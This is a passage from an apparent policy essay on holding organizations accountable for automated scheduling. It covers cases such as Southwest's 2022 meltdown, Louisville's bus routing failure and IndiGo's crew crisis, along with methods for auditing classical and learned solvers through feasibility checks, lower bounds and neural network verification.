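Karimi and colleagues rely on testing, rather than reading the code, to decide whether a heuristic is safe to use. They run it on about 28,000 new cases and calculate, with 99 percent confidence, whether it improves on the old rule even in the worst 5 percent of comparisons. Across seven types of problem, 24 of 35 attempts passed. What they call a certificate is a statistical result, not an independent auditor's finding, and it holds only for workloads like the ones tested. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) similarly warn in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* that code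 that scores well in a simulator may cost more or break requirements in real use. If conditions change, the company needs a new test, and until it has one, a dispatcher who understands the rule can better judge whether to keep using it.

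## The case for holding the organization liable for results

Requirements for audits, human command, explanations and readable code all regulate how a company makes its schedules. A regulator could instead judge the company by the flights, trains or power it delivers and let it choose its solver. The company would then pay for service failures regardless of what happened inside its software.

Holding an organization liable for results requires no access to its code. A regulator can count cancelled flights without knowing how an airline assigns its crews. Liability for results also deals with the excuse that Nissenbaum called "the computer as scapegoat", because an airline that owes a refund for any cancelled flight gains nothing by blaming its solver. And the company usually knows better than the regulator whether to spend money on software, staff or spare equipment.

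### How a penalty pays for slack

Slack is spare time or capacity that a company keeps in case something goes wrong. Suppose plant A has a 2 percent chance of failing at the start of the hour. If A fails while plant B is off, customers lose all 100 MWh. Keeping B idling would prevent this but adds $800 in start-up costs, so a solver that doesn't account for failures leaves B off.

Now suppose the regulator charges *P* dollars for every MWh the company fails to deliver. The expected penalty for leaving B off is 0.02 × 100 × *P*, or 2*P* dollars. If we ignore the small difference in running costs, B is worth keeping on when 2*P* is more than 800, or *P* is above 400. At 100 dollars per MWh, the expected penalty is 200 dollars, so the company saves money by leaving B off.

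How well liability for results works depends a lot on the size of the penalty and on whether anyone notices the failure. The sign error in Ontario's market-power tests didn't interrupt anyone's electricity, so a regulator who looked only at the service would have had no reason to act.

The main weakness of liability for results is that the penalty comes after the harm. A company can run with too little slack for years before a storm or a new rule exposes the problem. This happened at two airlines and, more quickly, on a city's school buses. As far as the public record shows, the solvers in these cases, and in an older dispute at a Dutch railway, were all classical rather than learned.

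### Southwest's crews in the wrong cities

In December 2022, a winter storm paralyzed Southwest Airlines' operations in Denver and Chicago (Fortune, 2023). According to Air Freight News, the storm left crews and planes scattered across 50 airports and overwhelmed the airline's outdated crew scheduling system. Southwest had to cancel most of its flights to reset the network. Between December 21 and January 2, it cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers.

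The failure was in recovery. Once crews are in the wrong cities, even a good schedule is little use, and the airline needs a new feasible one before the situation changes again. The official documents don't show whether the software searched too slowly or had outdated crew locations.

A year later, the US Department of Transportation announced a $140 million civil penalty against Southwest, 30 times larger than any it had previously imposed for consumer protection violations. The department's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023) lists three kinds of violation, none of which concerns the crew schedule. Southwest gave inadequate help by phone, failed to notify more than a million passengers promptly about changes to their flights, and paid thousands of refunds late. The department had also been investigating whether Southwest scheduled flights unrealistically, which is an unfair and deceptive practice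 under federal law, but it closed that investigation without a finding. Southwest settled but denied breaking any law.

Investigators looked closely at the software that handled refunds. They found that the refund website rejected requests in which a passenger had typed the letter O instead of a zero, without telling the passenger. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) mentions tens of thousands of pages of documents and several audits at the airline's headquarters, but neither it nor the order describes any examination of the crew scheduling system.

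The refund rule is a clear example of liability for results. The department considers it unfair to cancel a flight and withhold a refund, whatever the reason for the cancellation. The settlement's new vouchers, however, depend on the cause of the delay. Southwest agreed to give at least $75 to passengers who arrive three or more hours late for a reason within its control. Southwest itself decides, following the department's reporting rules, whether a delay counts if it began with snow and got worse because of crew scheduling. It had to give the department an overview of its method for disruptions with several causes.

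Southwest also paid the government less than the $140 million penalty. The US Department of Transportation subtracted $72 million in return for $90 million of future vouchers, and another $33 million for points that Southwest had already given to passengers. That left $35 million in cash, due in three installments. In December 2025, the department's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) replaced the last $11 million with a credit for the $112.4 million that Southwest had invested in its network control center, including optimizers to help aircraft and crews recover from disruptions. The refunds and reimbursements, at over $600 million, cost Southwest far more than the penalty did.

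The department justified the credit by pointing to Southwest's results. The airline ranked third among the ten largest US carriers for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. This is encouraging, but Southwest had spent over $1 billion across its operations, so it is hard to say how much the optimizers contributed. The rankings also don't show how the optimizers would perform in another storm like the one in 2022.

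### Louisville's school buses

In Louisville, Kentucky, the problems began before the solver ran. The local school district, Jefferson County Public Schools, was short of bus drivers, and in 2021 it hired a company called AlphaRoute to find school start times and bus routes that would need fewer drivers. The solver was probably classical, since AlphaRoute told the school board that its plan came from algorithms and mathematical modeling. But this is less certain than in the other cases, because Schreiner (2023) reports that AlphaRoute also promoted its machine-learning technology.

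The new routes failed on the first day of school, August 9, 2023, and the district cancelled more than a week of classes. It then commissioned an independent audit from Prismatic Services. *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* shows that the district's goals changed when they were translated into an optimization problem. The district had asked for shorter rides, less crowded buses and later starts for older students. AlphaRoute's notes instead listed using fewer buses and moving certain groups of schools earlier or later, and did not mention crowding or long rides.

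AlphaRoute also tightened several time allowances:

| Limit | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later entry |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival before the morning bell | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before afternoon dismissal | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Longest ride | Formerly 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

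Magnet schools are specialized schools that draw students from across the district. The district shares the blame for some of these numbers, because it put question marks after several of its answers.

The changes matter because they let the solver give each bus more work and still report a feasible schedule. For a run with 10 stops and 40 students, the district's figures allow 1,000 seconds for loading, while AlphaRoute's allow 500, a difference of more than eight minutes. Over three such runs, the schedule allows 25 fewer minutes for loading.

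Delays also carried over from one run to the next. Drivers were used to making two runs each morning and afternoon. Under the new plan, most buses made three in the morning, and more than half made four or five in the afternoon. In a survey that Prismatic Services began in December, 56 percent of principals at the earliest-starting schools said that the last morning bus arrived by the first bell, compared with none at the latest-starting schools.

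The input data was also poor. AlphaRoute asked for ridership data only after the district had settled the start times. The district appears to have sent a list of every student eligible for a bus, without estimating how many would ride. An estimate could have freed some buses.

The district might still have caught the errors with more time. It had expected routes to review in March and May, but AlphaRoute delivered the final version around July 17 and later described it as only "about 80% complete". The district had largely left its own transportation staff out of the planning. When the bus coordinators saw the routes, they found missing students, late arrivals and runs that were too long. They worked 35 days in a row trying to fix these problems. Several days before school started, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

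Prismatic Services examined the limits, the data and the routes, but apparently not the code. It couldn't tell whether the solver had started with later times for all the older students and then moved some schools back, or had never prioritized later times. Instead, it looked at a map and found that Atherton High School, which started at 7:40, needed 23 buses in the morning, while two nearby elementary schools that started at 9:40 needed 13 and 10. Exchanging the start times therefore looked possible. This check is rough because it ignores what each bus has to do next, but it raises a good question about the schedule without requiring any knowledge of the solver.

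The audit blamed both AlphaRoute and the district's central office, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, said that several findings were untrue, and the company sent school board members a 16-page response. WHAS11 reports that the district's superintendent accepted most of the findings but called some inaccurate. This is the problem of many hands, and the auditors could not settle it with a penalty. A fine on the district would have been an odd remedy anyway, since it would have come out of the budget for the same students.

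The students bore some of the burden of the repair when the school board approved cuts to transportation for magnet schools in April 2024 (Louisville Public Media, 2024).

### IndiGo's tight rosters

IndiGo, India's largest airline, had too little slack when safety rules changed. The Free Press Journal's *DGCA Panel Submits Confidential Report On IndiGo Crisis* reports that the new rules, which took full effect on November 1, 2025, raised pilots' weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours and capped night landings. In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, the aviation minister, Naidu (2025), says IndiGo had assured the government that it would comply fully. Between December 3 and 5, the airline cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers.

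The aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), set up a committee of four officials to investigate. Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Disruptions in Dec* (2026) reports that the DGCA listed "over-optimisation of operations" among the main causes, along with poor preparation for the new rules and deficiencies in software support. According to The Tribune, IndiGo had focused on getting as much use as possible out of its crews and aircraft, which left little spare time in the rosters. The rosters relied on long duty periods, last-minute aircraft swaps and crews flying as passengers to reach their next job.

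A solver that fills every duty period up to the legal limit could be solving the problem correctly as formulated, so the word "over-optimisation" may be misleading. The mistake is to leave the value of a spare crew out of the formulation. A solver also can't make up for a shortage of pilots, and IndiGo acknowledged to the DGCA that it had failed to anticipate how many crew members the new rules would require, as Business Standard reports.

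Unlike the American investigators, the Indian committee seems to have examined the scheduling software. Republic World's *IndiGo Slapped With Rs 22 Crore Fine Over Massive Flight Disruptions* reports that the committee studied network planning, rostering and the software in use. But the committee's report is confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the software's deficiencies were or whether they involved the solver.

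IndiGo's parent company listed the consequences in a stock exchange filing, InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2026). The DGCA:

- fined the airline 222 million rupees, most of it a daily charge for 68 days of continued non-compliance with the new rules
- cautioned the chief executive and warned the chief operating officer, who held the formal post of "accountable manager"
- warned the head of the operations control center and told IndiGo to remove him from his duties
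- warned three other managers, including the one in charge of crew planning
- required a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees.

Requiring the airline to name an accountable manager before anything goes wrong is one answer to the problem of many hands. The fine looks weaker, since it comes to less than 740 rupees for each affected passenger, while IndiGo itself gave the worst-affected passengers vouchers for 10,000 rupees. Mark Martin, an aviation consultant, put the fine at about $2.2 million and said IndiGo had been "let off the hook easily", according to Outlook Business.

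The bank guarantee may have more effect. The DGCA releases the money in stages as it verifies reforms, with 150 million rupees tied to staffing, rostering and fatigue management, and another 150 million to digital systems and resilience. The regulator has to approve the digital upgrades before IndiGo gets the second part back, so the penalty for a bad result led to the kind of inspection that liability for results is supposed to make unnecessary.

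The DGCA also cut IndiGo's winter schedule by 10 percent. The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026) links the disruption to the chief executive's later departure. It puts IndiGo's share of the domestic market at 66 percent, so many passengers would struggle to punish the airline by switching to another.

India's competition authority opened its own investigation in February 2026, and IndiGo responded by offering commitments. The Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026) summarizes them. They include automatic refunds, meals and accommodation, and apply when the airline cancels more than 30 percent of a day's planned capacity. Prokerala's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer* (2026) adds that a crisis group would meet online within 15 minutes. The threshold excludes cancellations caused by bad weather, technical failures and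 other events beyond IndiGo's control, so a collapse like Southwest's, which began with a storm, might not trigger the commitments.

### Crew demands at Netherlands Railways

Netherlands Railways faced pressure from its employees rather than a regulator. Around 2001, drivers and conductors objected to optimized schedules that kept them going back and forth on the same few lines, and the dispute led to strikes. Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues describe the settlement in *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (2005). The two sides agreed on rules, known as "Sharing Sweet and Sour", to make the work more varied and divide its popular and unpopular parts more fairly among crew bases.

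The planners then wrote these rules into the scheduling model. One rule might limit the least popular lines to 40 percent of any base's work. The solver still looks for the cheapest schedule, but it can no longer save money by giving one base most of the unpopular work.

The fault was in the goal and the limits, which left out something the crews cared about. The crews held the company responsible without needing anyone to examine the solver, because they could see what was wrong with their own working days. This is the only one of the four cases in which the people affected got their demands directly into the formulation, and they could do so because they were organized and could stop the trains. Louisville's parents and IndiGo's passengers had no similar power.

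### What went wrong outside the search

The public record doesn't show that a solver solved its assigned problem badly in any of these cases. The Southwest case comes closest, because the airline's system couldn't handle the number of changes. In the other cases, the trouble came from the instructions and data people gave the solver and how much slack they left. A solver that minimizes cost will tend to use up any slack that the formulation doesn't protect, because idle crews and early buses cost money.

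Louisville's school bus routes are a strong argument for judging results. If the arithmetic was right, an auditor who tested the routes against the limit of arriving five minutes before the bell might have passed them, even though parents whose children came home hours late would have rejected them.

The cases also show that a regulator can penalize a company without the public learning why the service failed. The US investigation into scheduling closed without a finding, and the Indian report is secret. By far the most detailed public account came from Louisville's audit, which the district commissioned voluntarily and which carried no penalty. A company that expects a large fine has a reason to say as little as possible, so a regulator that relies on fines should probably also require a published investigation after a serious failure.

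### Would a penalty reach the vendor?

Regulators in these cases penalized the organization that used the software, and in India its managers too. Outside vendors were involved in Southwest's flight notifications and had told the airline that some were going out late, but the department penalized only Southwest. The DGCA treated deficient software support as a reason to act against IndiGo, and no action against a supplier appears in the published accounts.

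Holding the organization liable is sensible for passengers, because they have one company to complain to. But the vendor then loses money only if its customer can recover the cost under their contract or take its business elsewhere. A license that disclaims the vendor's responsibility can block a contract claim. A vendor's past problems don't always drive customers away, either. Schreiner reports that AlphaRoute had run into similar problems in two Ohio cities in 2022, the year before its routes failed in Louisville.

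With a learned solver, an organization would probably find it even harder to pass the cost on to the vendor. In Louisville, the district could at least point to a spreadsheet in which the vendor had entered 5 minutes instead of 15 to 20. If a model had learned from past routes to schedule arrivals with little margin, there might be no such entry. The vendor could also blame distribution shift, a change in conditions that makes new cases unlike those the model was trained on. Southwest's storm and India's new rest rules could both be examples.

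Suppose IndiGo had used a learned solver that produced rosters directly. With a classical solver, a planner can raise the weekly rest limit from 36 to 48 hours, and the solver will either produce a roster that meets the new limit or report that it can't. A model trained on rosters with 36 hours of rest might keep producing them until someone retrained it. Unless the contract made the vendor responsible for retraining, IndiGo would pay the fine and have little chance of recovering it from the vendor. AI statutes might let a regulator act against the vendor more directly, but none of these penalties relied on such a statute.

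A company that expects to pay for every failure has a reason to ask for terms such as detailed logs, retraining when the rules change, and a promise to share the cost of fines before it buys. A large airline may be able to insist on those terms, but a school district that is short of drivers and hired its vendor without competing bids probably can't.

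## Can a schedule be checked without seeing inside the solver?

The audits in Western Australia, Ireland, Ontario and New Zealand all judged the software mainly by its answers. Whether the same approach can work for a learned solver depends on what the auditor wants to know. There are four separate questions:

- Is the schedule feasible?
- Is its cost close to the lowest possible?
- When several schedules cost almost the same, is the choice between them fair?
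- Will the solver do as well tomorrow as it did in the tests?

An outsider with the formulation and the data can check the feasibility and cost of any single schedule, whatever kind of solver produced it. Fairness is hard to check even with a classical solver. Learned solvers cause the most trouble when the outsider tries to predict how they will behave tomorrow.

### Checking the limits

Checking a schedule is much easier than finding one. In the two-plant example, "A on, 100 MW" passes because it meets the demand and A can produce up to 150 MW. Real schedules take longer to check but are not much harder. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018), in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, built a one-day case with 1,011 generators, 121,321 variables and 291,211 constraints from data on PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. A laptop can check a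 schedule of this size almost immediately by putting its numbers into the formulas, whereas finding the best schedule means searching a vast number of on/off combinations.

An auditor may have to solve the grid's physical equations before checking whether a schedule respects transmission line limits, because the way power divides among the lines depends on voltages across the grid. This calculation is standard and doesn't require access to the solver.

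### Proving that a schedule is nearly the cheapest

We can't tell from a schedule's cost of 3,000 dollars whether a cheaper one exists. For that we need a lower bound, a cost that no feasible schedule can go below.

The usual way to get a lower bound on cost is to relax the problem by allowing plants to be fractionally on. A plant that is two-thirds on incurs two-thirds of its start-up cost and can produce up to 100 MW. The cheapest relaxed schedule runs plant A two-thirds on, for 667 dollars in start-up costs and 2,000 dollars in energy, or 2,667 dollars in total. Every real schedule is also allowed in the relaxed problem, so none can cost less than this. The bound is 333 dollars less than A's 3,000-dollar schedule, so it certifies only that no real schedule is more than 11.1 percent cheaper.

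A classical solver closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases:

1. If A is on, the cheapest schedule costs 3,000 dollars, even if B may be fractionally on.
2. If A is off, B can supply everything while two-thirds on, for 2,743 dollars. The overall lower bound is now 2,743 dollars, and the gap is 8.6 percent.
3. Splitting the "A off" case again, B costs 3,010 dollars if it is fully on, and demand goes unmet if it is off.

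No remaining case can cost less than 3,000 dollars, so A's schedule is optimal. An auditor can verify this without trusting the solver. If the solver saves its list of cases, a separate program can check that they cover every possibility and that each bound is correct. The auditor can also run a different solver for longer to get an independent bound.

On a large problem, the solver usually stops before the gap reaches zero. If it found B's 3,010-dollar schedule first and had raised the lower bound to 2,995 dollars, the gap would be just under 0.5 percent. With a tolerance of 0.5 percent, the solver could return B's schedule, and an auditor would have to pass it.

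### Ten dollars of cost, thousands in payments

Choosing B over A adds only 10 dollars to the total cost, but it can greatly change what other firms earn, because many markets pay every plant the same price, set by the cost of one more megawatt-hour.

Suppose demand is 1,100 MWh, and a cheap third plant, C, always supplies 1,000 of it. Plants A and B compete for the remaining 100 MWh, as before. If the price doesn't cover a running plant's costs, the market makes up the difference with a "make-whole" payment.

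| | A runs | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | 20.00 dollars | 22.10 dollars |
| Paid to C | 20,000 dollars | 22,100 dollars |
| Paid to A or B, including make-whole payment | 3,000 dollars | 3,010 dollars |
| Total paid by customers | 23,000 dollars | 25,110 dollars |

A 10-dollar difference in cost therefore moves 2,100 dollars from customers to C, even though C did nothing different. A and B recover only the costs they stated in their offers. The owner of the plant that stays off loses whatever profit was built into its offer.

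Researchers noticed this problem as electricity markets were opening to competition. Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997), in *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, adapted a scheduling program from the Californian utility PG&E to simulate an auction. They found that switching between near-optimal schedules that cost almost the same could significantly change individual plants' profits, especially for plants that often set the price. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda found the same effect in a 17-plant case, published in a journal article the same year.

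Their solver used Lagrangian relaxation, which the Irish auditors later found could miss feasible schedules. In 2008, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren examined whether better solvers would fix the problem in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, using real offers from 276 plants in New England. With Lagrangian relaxation, the older method, they produced 11 schedules that all cost within 1.82 percent of the best one. Each changed the earnings of 109 to 141 plants.

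They then solved the same problem with a modern classical solver, which found five near-optimal schedules on its way to the best one. One of the five cost only $398 more than the optimum of $8.07 million, but its price for one hour was $114.95 per MWh, compared with $59.72 in the best schedule. Two of the plants had made identical offers, and only the best schedule treated them identically.

Make-whole payments removed almost all of the differences in earnings in that simplified problem, but not in a version with more of the market's rules. In that version, one schedule with a gap of 0.13 percent changed plants' earnings by an average of 4 cents per MWh. The next four schedules were closer to the optimum but changed earnings by 17 to 20 cents. A tighter tolerance therefore doesn't reliably make the payments more accurate.

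Eldridge and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They collected 100 schedules for their PJM case, all within 0.1 percent of the optimum. The most expensive schedule cost about $28,000 more than the cheapest, but total payments for energy ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million. That $7.7 million range is about a quarter of the cost of running the system. The 100 schedules were the ones the solver happened to find, so they don't show how large the typical difference would be.

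A different pricing rule can remove much of this effect. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, a follow-up by Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, calculated prices from a relaxed problem in which plants can be fractionally on. In the three-plant example, that price is 26.67 dollars whether A or B runs, so choosing B costs customers only 10 dollars more. On four PJM cases, the ordinary rule shifted payments worth an average of 0.8 percent of total cost, compared with 0.01 percent under the relaxed rule. The relaxed rule makes the price much higher in the three-plant example, but a similar rule raised energy payments by less than 1 percent in the 2018 PJM case.

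A better pricing rule protects customers and plant C, but it doesn't decide whether A or B should run. A published rule for exact ties wouldn't help A's owner, because A was 10 dollars cheaper. IESO's *Day-Ahead Market Calculation Engine Detailed Design* (2021) includes a tie-breaking step for variable generation, such as wind. The owner could ask for a rerun with A required to be on, which would show the difference in cost. An auditor could also check a year's near-ties. If one company's plants won most of them, the operator would need to explain why.

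These disputes could end up in court. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that a plant owner who knew that a cheaper schedule would have paid them more could call the operator's choice arbitrary. As of 2018, nobody had argued this in legal proceedings, possibly because owners didn't know what they would have earned under a different schedule.

All of these studies used classical solvers, so an unfair choice between near-equal schedules is not a new problem that learning creates.

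### When a learned model guides a classical solver

A classical solver can still prove its result when a learned model only suggests the starting point. If the model suggests B, the solver still has to establish a lower bound and continue until the gap is within the tolerance. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) report in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* that learned starting points made solvers about 2 to 25 times faster in earlier research while keeping these guarantees.

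The proof is weaker if the model can fix some decisions. Suppose it fixes A as off. The solver will then prove that 3,010 dollars is the lowest possible cost and report a gap of zero, but both results hold only for the problem with A off. An auditor should therefore ask for a lower bound on the full problem, with none of the model's decisions fixed.

Even a harmless-looking starting point can affect fairness. A solver that starts from B's schedule may stop there if the gap is small enough. If the model had learned to favor B because B ran often in the past, B could keep winning near-ties without any schedule failing an audit. The size of this effect in practice is unclear, but an auditor could test for it by rerunning past days without the model's suggestions.

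### A proxy that provides its own lower bound

A solution proxy outputs a schedule directly, without a search that could produce a proof. Klamkin and colleagues describe proxies with average gaps under 1 percent but worst cases above 100 percent, on inputs of the kind they were trained for. A dispatcher can't tell from the average whether a particular schedule is one of the bad ones.

Their solution is to train a second model that outputs a lower bound. It may seem odd to trust a learned model with a proof, but the method turns any guess into a valid bound. Here is how a similar calculation works in the original two-plant example:

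1. Guess a price for power.
2. Work out the most that each plant could earn at that price if it chose its own output, after paying its costs. A plant that would lose money stays off and earns zero.
3. Multiply the price by the demand of 100 MWh, and subtract the plants' best possible profits.

| Guessed price | A's best profit | B's best profit | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.00 dollars | 0 | 0 | 2,500 dollars |
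| 26.67 dollars | 0 | 0 | 2,667 dollars |
| 30.00 dollars | 500 dollars | 385 dollars | 2,115 dollars |

The cost of any feasible schedule equals the value of the power at the guessed price minus the plants' profits. Those profits can't exceed the maximum possible, so the cost can't be lower than the bound. The bound is valid for any guess, though a bad guess makes it weak. The auditor can check the arithmetic without knowing where the guess came from.

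Klamkin and colleagues use this idea in a hybrid solver. One model predicts the schedule and another predicts the prices. If the gap between the schedule's cost and the bound is within a tolerance the user sets, the hybrid returns the schedule. Otherwise, it passes the case to a classical solver.

Tests of the hybrid used grids based on the European transmission system, the largest of which had 9,241 buses, or connection points. The classical solver took about 12 minutes for 240,000 cases. The hybrid was about 925 times faster with a tolerance of 1 percent, but at most about 80 times faster with a tolerance of 0.5 percent, because more cases went to the classical solver.

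These impressive results concern only economic dispatch, which sets the output of plants that are already on. There, a perfect guess can close the gap. If A and B are both already on, a guessed price of 20 dollars gives a bound of 2,000 dollars, the cost of the cheapest output. Once start-up decisions are included, the best bound in the table is 2,667 dollars, so even a perfect proxy would appear to be 11.1 percent from the optimum, and the hybrid would call the classical solver every time.

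The prospects for a useful bound may be better on larger grids. Eldridge and colleagues compared two ways to write the limits in a unit commitment problem on a test system with 96 generators. Both formulations allowed exactly the same real schedules, but the gap to the relaxed problem averaged 0.28 percent with one and about 30 percent with the other. A useful bound for unit commitment therefore seems possible, but only if people write the formulation carefully.

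*Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) instead narrows the gap statistically, using conformal prediction. This method uses errors on past cases to set a range that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The range can be more useful than a strict bound, but the probability is reliable only if new cases resemble the past ones, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as a proof.

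### Repairing an infeasible schedule

A proxy can also output a schedule that breaks a limit. *Optimization Learning* describes adding a final repair or completion step that makes the schedule feasible whatever the model predicted.

Klamkin and colleagues use a simple repair to balance supply and demand. If the plants produce too little, each one increases its output by the same share of its unused capacity. Suppose demand is 100 MW, both plants are on, and the model predicts 60 MW from A and 20 MW from B. The plants are 20 MW short and have 220 MW of unused capacity, so each uses one-eleventh of its own. A rises to about 68 MW and B to about 32 MW.

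The repaired schedule is feasible, but it costs about $3,867, compared with $3,000 for running A alone, because the repair can't switch off a plant that should never have started. Feasibility and cost therefore need separate checks.

The repair also doesn't prevent overloaded lines, because this formulation allows a line to exceed its limit and adds a large penalty to the cost for each overload. An overload that the best schedule would avoid should widen the gap and send the case to the classical solver. An auditor would still need to know which limits are strict and which can be exceeded with a penalty, like those AEMO's dispatch engine relaxed.

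### Why a step-by-step policy needs simulation

A policy that chooses one action at a time may not produce a complete schedule for an auditor to check beforehand. A program can test whether the next action breaks a limit, but this test can miss actions that cause problems later. Suppose two plants each take two hours to start, and demand will begin at eight o'clock. Leaving both off at six breaks no limit then, but makes it impossible to meet demand at eight.

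Once the day is over, an auditor can compare the policy's total cost with a lower bound calculated from what happened. This comparison is harsh, because the policy had to act without that information. NESO's estimate of the cost of skipped batteries has a similar flaw.

To judge the policy in advance, someone has to run it on many simulated days. If it gets through 1,000 independent days without a failure, we can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 0.3 percent a day, which would still allow about one failure a year. Showing with the same confidence that failures happen less than once in ten years would take about 11,000 days without a failure. Both results would apply only to days like the simulated ones.

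### Proving what a neural network cannot do

Testing covers only the cases someone tries. Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a neural network could break a limit on any input within a stated range, such as every combination of demands between 60 and 100 percent of normal.

Early research on power grids treated this check as another optimization problem. In 2020, Venzke and colleagues represented a neural network's internal on/off switches as yes-or-no variables, like the on/off decisions in unit commitment, and used a classical solver to search for the input that caused the worst violation. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of method gives exact answers but becomes too slow for large networks.

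Newer methods trace the whole range of inputs through the network at once. At each layer, they calculate upper and lower bounds on the true values. If the final upper bound is below the limit, the network is safe throughout the range. If it is above the limit, the network may be unsafe or the bound may be too loose. The software then splits the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation until it finds a proof or a real violation, or runs out of time.

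Giraud and colleagues applied this to networks that predict the cheapest way to run grids with 57 to 793 buses. Some networks had ordinary training, and others also received a penalty during training for their calculated worst case. One result for the largest grid shows how far testing and verification can differ. The figures are for the worst breach of a voltage limit, as a multiple of normal voltage:

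| Training | Worst breach in 5,000 test cases | Certified ceiling on the worst breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 53 |
| With worst-case penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A breach of 53 times the normal voltage is absurd and mainly shows how loose the calculation was for the ordinary network. For the other network, the true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35, a much more useful result, though 0.35 is still far too high for a real grid. The penalty did better on the 57-bus grid, where the researchers could rule out overloaded lines.

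Improving the guarantee may have made the predictions less accurate. On the 793-bus grid, the ordinary network's predictions of the power delivered to individual loads were off by about 10 percent and the penalized network's by about 15 percent, so a network that is easier to verify can also be less accurate. The guarantees also don't cover limits on how fast plants can change their output, which matter a great deal in unit commitment.

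*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) checks whether a network's predicted voltages stay within safe limits when its inputs change slightly. This could help with small measurement errors, but the grid's layout stays fixed, so the check wouldn't cover a line going out of service. It also tests the predicted voltage rather than the real one, so a useless network that always predicted a normal voltage would pass.

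The verification tools are improving, but they need auditing too. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, whose 2026 test problems included one on power flow. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organizers' report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

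In earlier years, the organizers allowed for small rounding errors when they checked a reported violation, so one tool could prove a network safe, another could report a violation, and both could count as correct. In 2026, they tightened the rule and specified which software version to use for checking. They acknowledge that the result can still depend on numerical details when an output is extremely close to a limit. An auditor who certifies a network should therefore record the network and the software and hardware that ran it.

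### When conditions change

Distribution shift, when new cases stop resembling the training data, is mainly a problem for learned solvers, which may keep applying a pattern that no longer fits. Classical solvers can also do badly on unusual days, for example by running out of time, but they still apply the limits as written.

Suppose a proxy has only seen demand between 100 and 140 MW and has learned always to run A alone. The checks would catch some of its mistakes but not others:

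- At 160 MW, A can't meet demand alone. The feasibility check fails, and the dispatcher finds out at once.
- At 90 MW, A costs 2,800 dollars and B costs 2,789. The proxy's choice is wrong by 11 dollars, or 0.4 percent, so it passes a 1 percent tolerance. If demand stayed low for a year, B's owner could lose the business every day without triggering an alarm.

There is little direct evidence from power grids. The clearest examples of failure are the routing solvers that struggled with clustered stops and the machine-written packing heuristic that did badly on new problems. The guarantees in Giraud and colleagues' paper apply only when demand is between 60 and 100 percent of its normal maximum, but a grid operator is likely to care most about days with unusually high demand.

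A hybrid solver handles this better than a proxy on its own, because a poor prediction should produce a wide gap and send the case to the classical solver. But if one case in ten needs the classical solver, the hybrid can be at most about ten times faster than the classical solver alone, however quick the proxy is. A control room that depends on a thousandfold speed-up could lose it during a heat wave, so it should keep enough computing power to manage without it.

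### Which audit practices still work

**Publication** works almost the same way for a learned solver as for a classical one. Both have to satisfy the same formulation, so outsiders need the same document. IESO released its design for a new day-ahead engine for outside comment in July 2020, almost five years before the market opened, and revised it the following January. For a learned solver, the operator should also publish the tolerance, the rule for near-ties and the range of conditions covered in training. If the solver is a policy, the operator should publish the reward it was trained on, since a policy can score well on a reward that leaves out part of the formulation. Publishing the model's internal numbers would add little for most readers.

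**Certification** has to change more. The Irish auditors could use an invented power system with only a few generators because the same code would later schedule the real one. This doesn't work for proxies like the ones above, since the researchers trained a separate network for each grid. A network for two plants would be a different model from one for 1,000, so passing a test on one would be little evidence about the other. Auditors also can't switch off most of a network's features to isolate a fault, as they did in Western Australia.

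Certifying the software around the model makes more sense than certifying the model itself. The feasibility check, the repair, the lower-bound calculation and the switch to a classical solver are ordinary code that auditors can test with small cases. If these parts work, a bad model can waste time, but the check will reject any schedule with too large a gap. A policy has no equivalent protection for the whole day, so its certificate would have to rest on simulations and list the conditions they covered.

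**Replication** still works if the second solver is a classical one. *HIPPO* (Pan, 2023) describes a possible model from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a separate program for day-ahead unit commitment that its developers validated with MISO and the vendor GE. An auditor could give a program like this the same inputs as a learned solver and compare the costs. The schedules themselves will often differ, because the two programs may stop at different near-optimal answers.

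Rebuilding the learned model from its description is less useful. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two attempts produce different networks. When Klamkin and colleagues repeated their training with different starting numbers, the speed-up on one grid averaged 589 times but varied by about a third. To reproduce a past schedule, the operator has to keep the exact model. Storing it should be easy, since the 7.4 million numbers in Klamkin and colleagues' largest pair of models would fit in about 30 megabytes.

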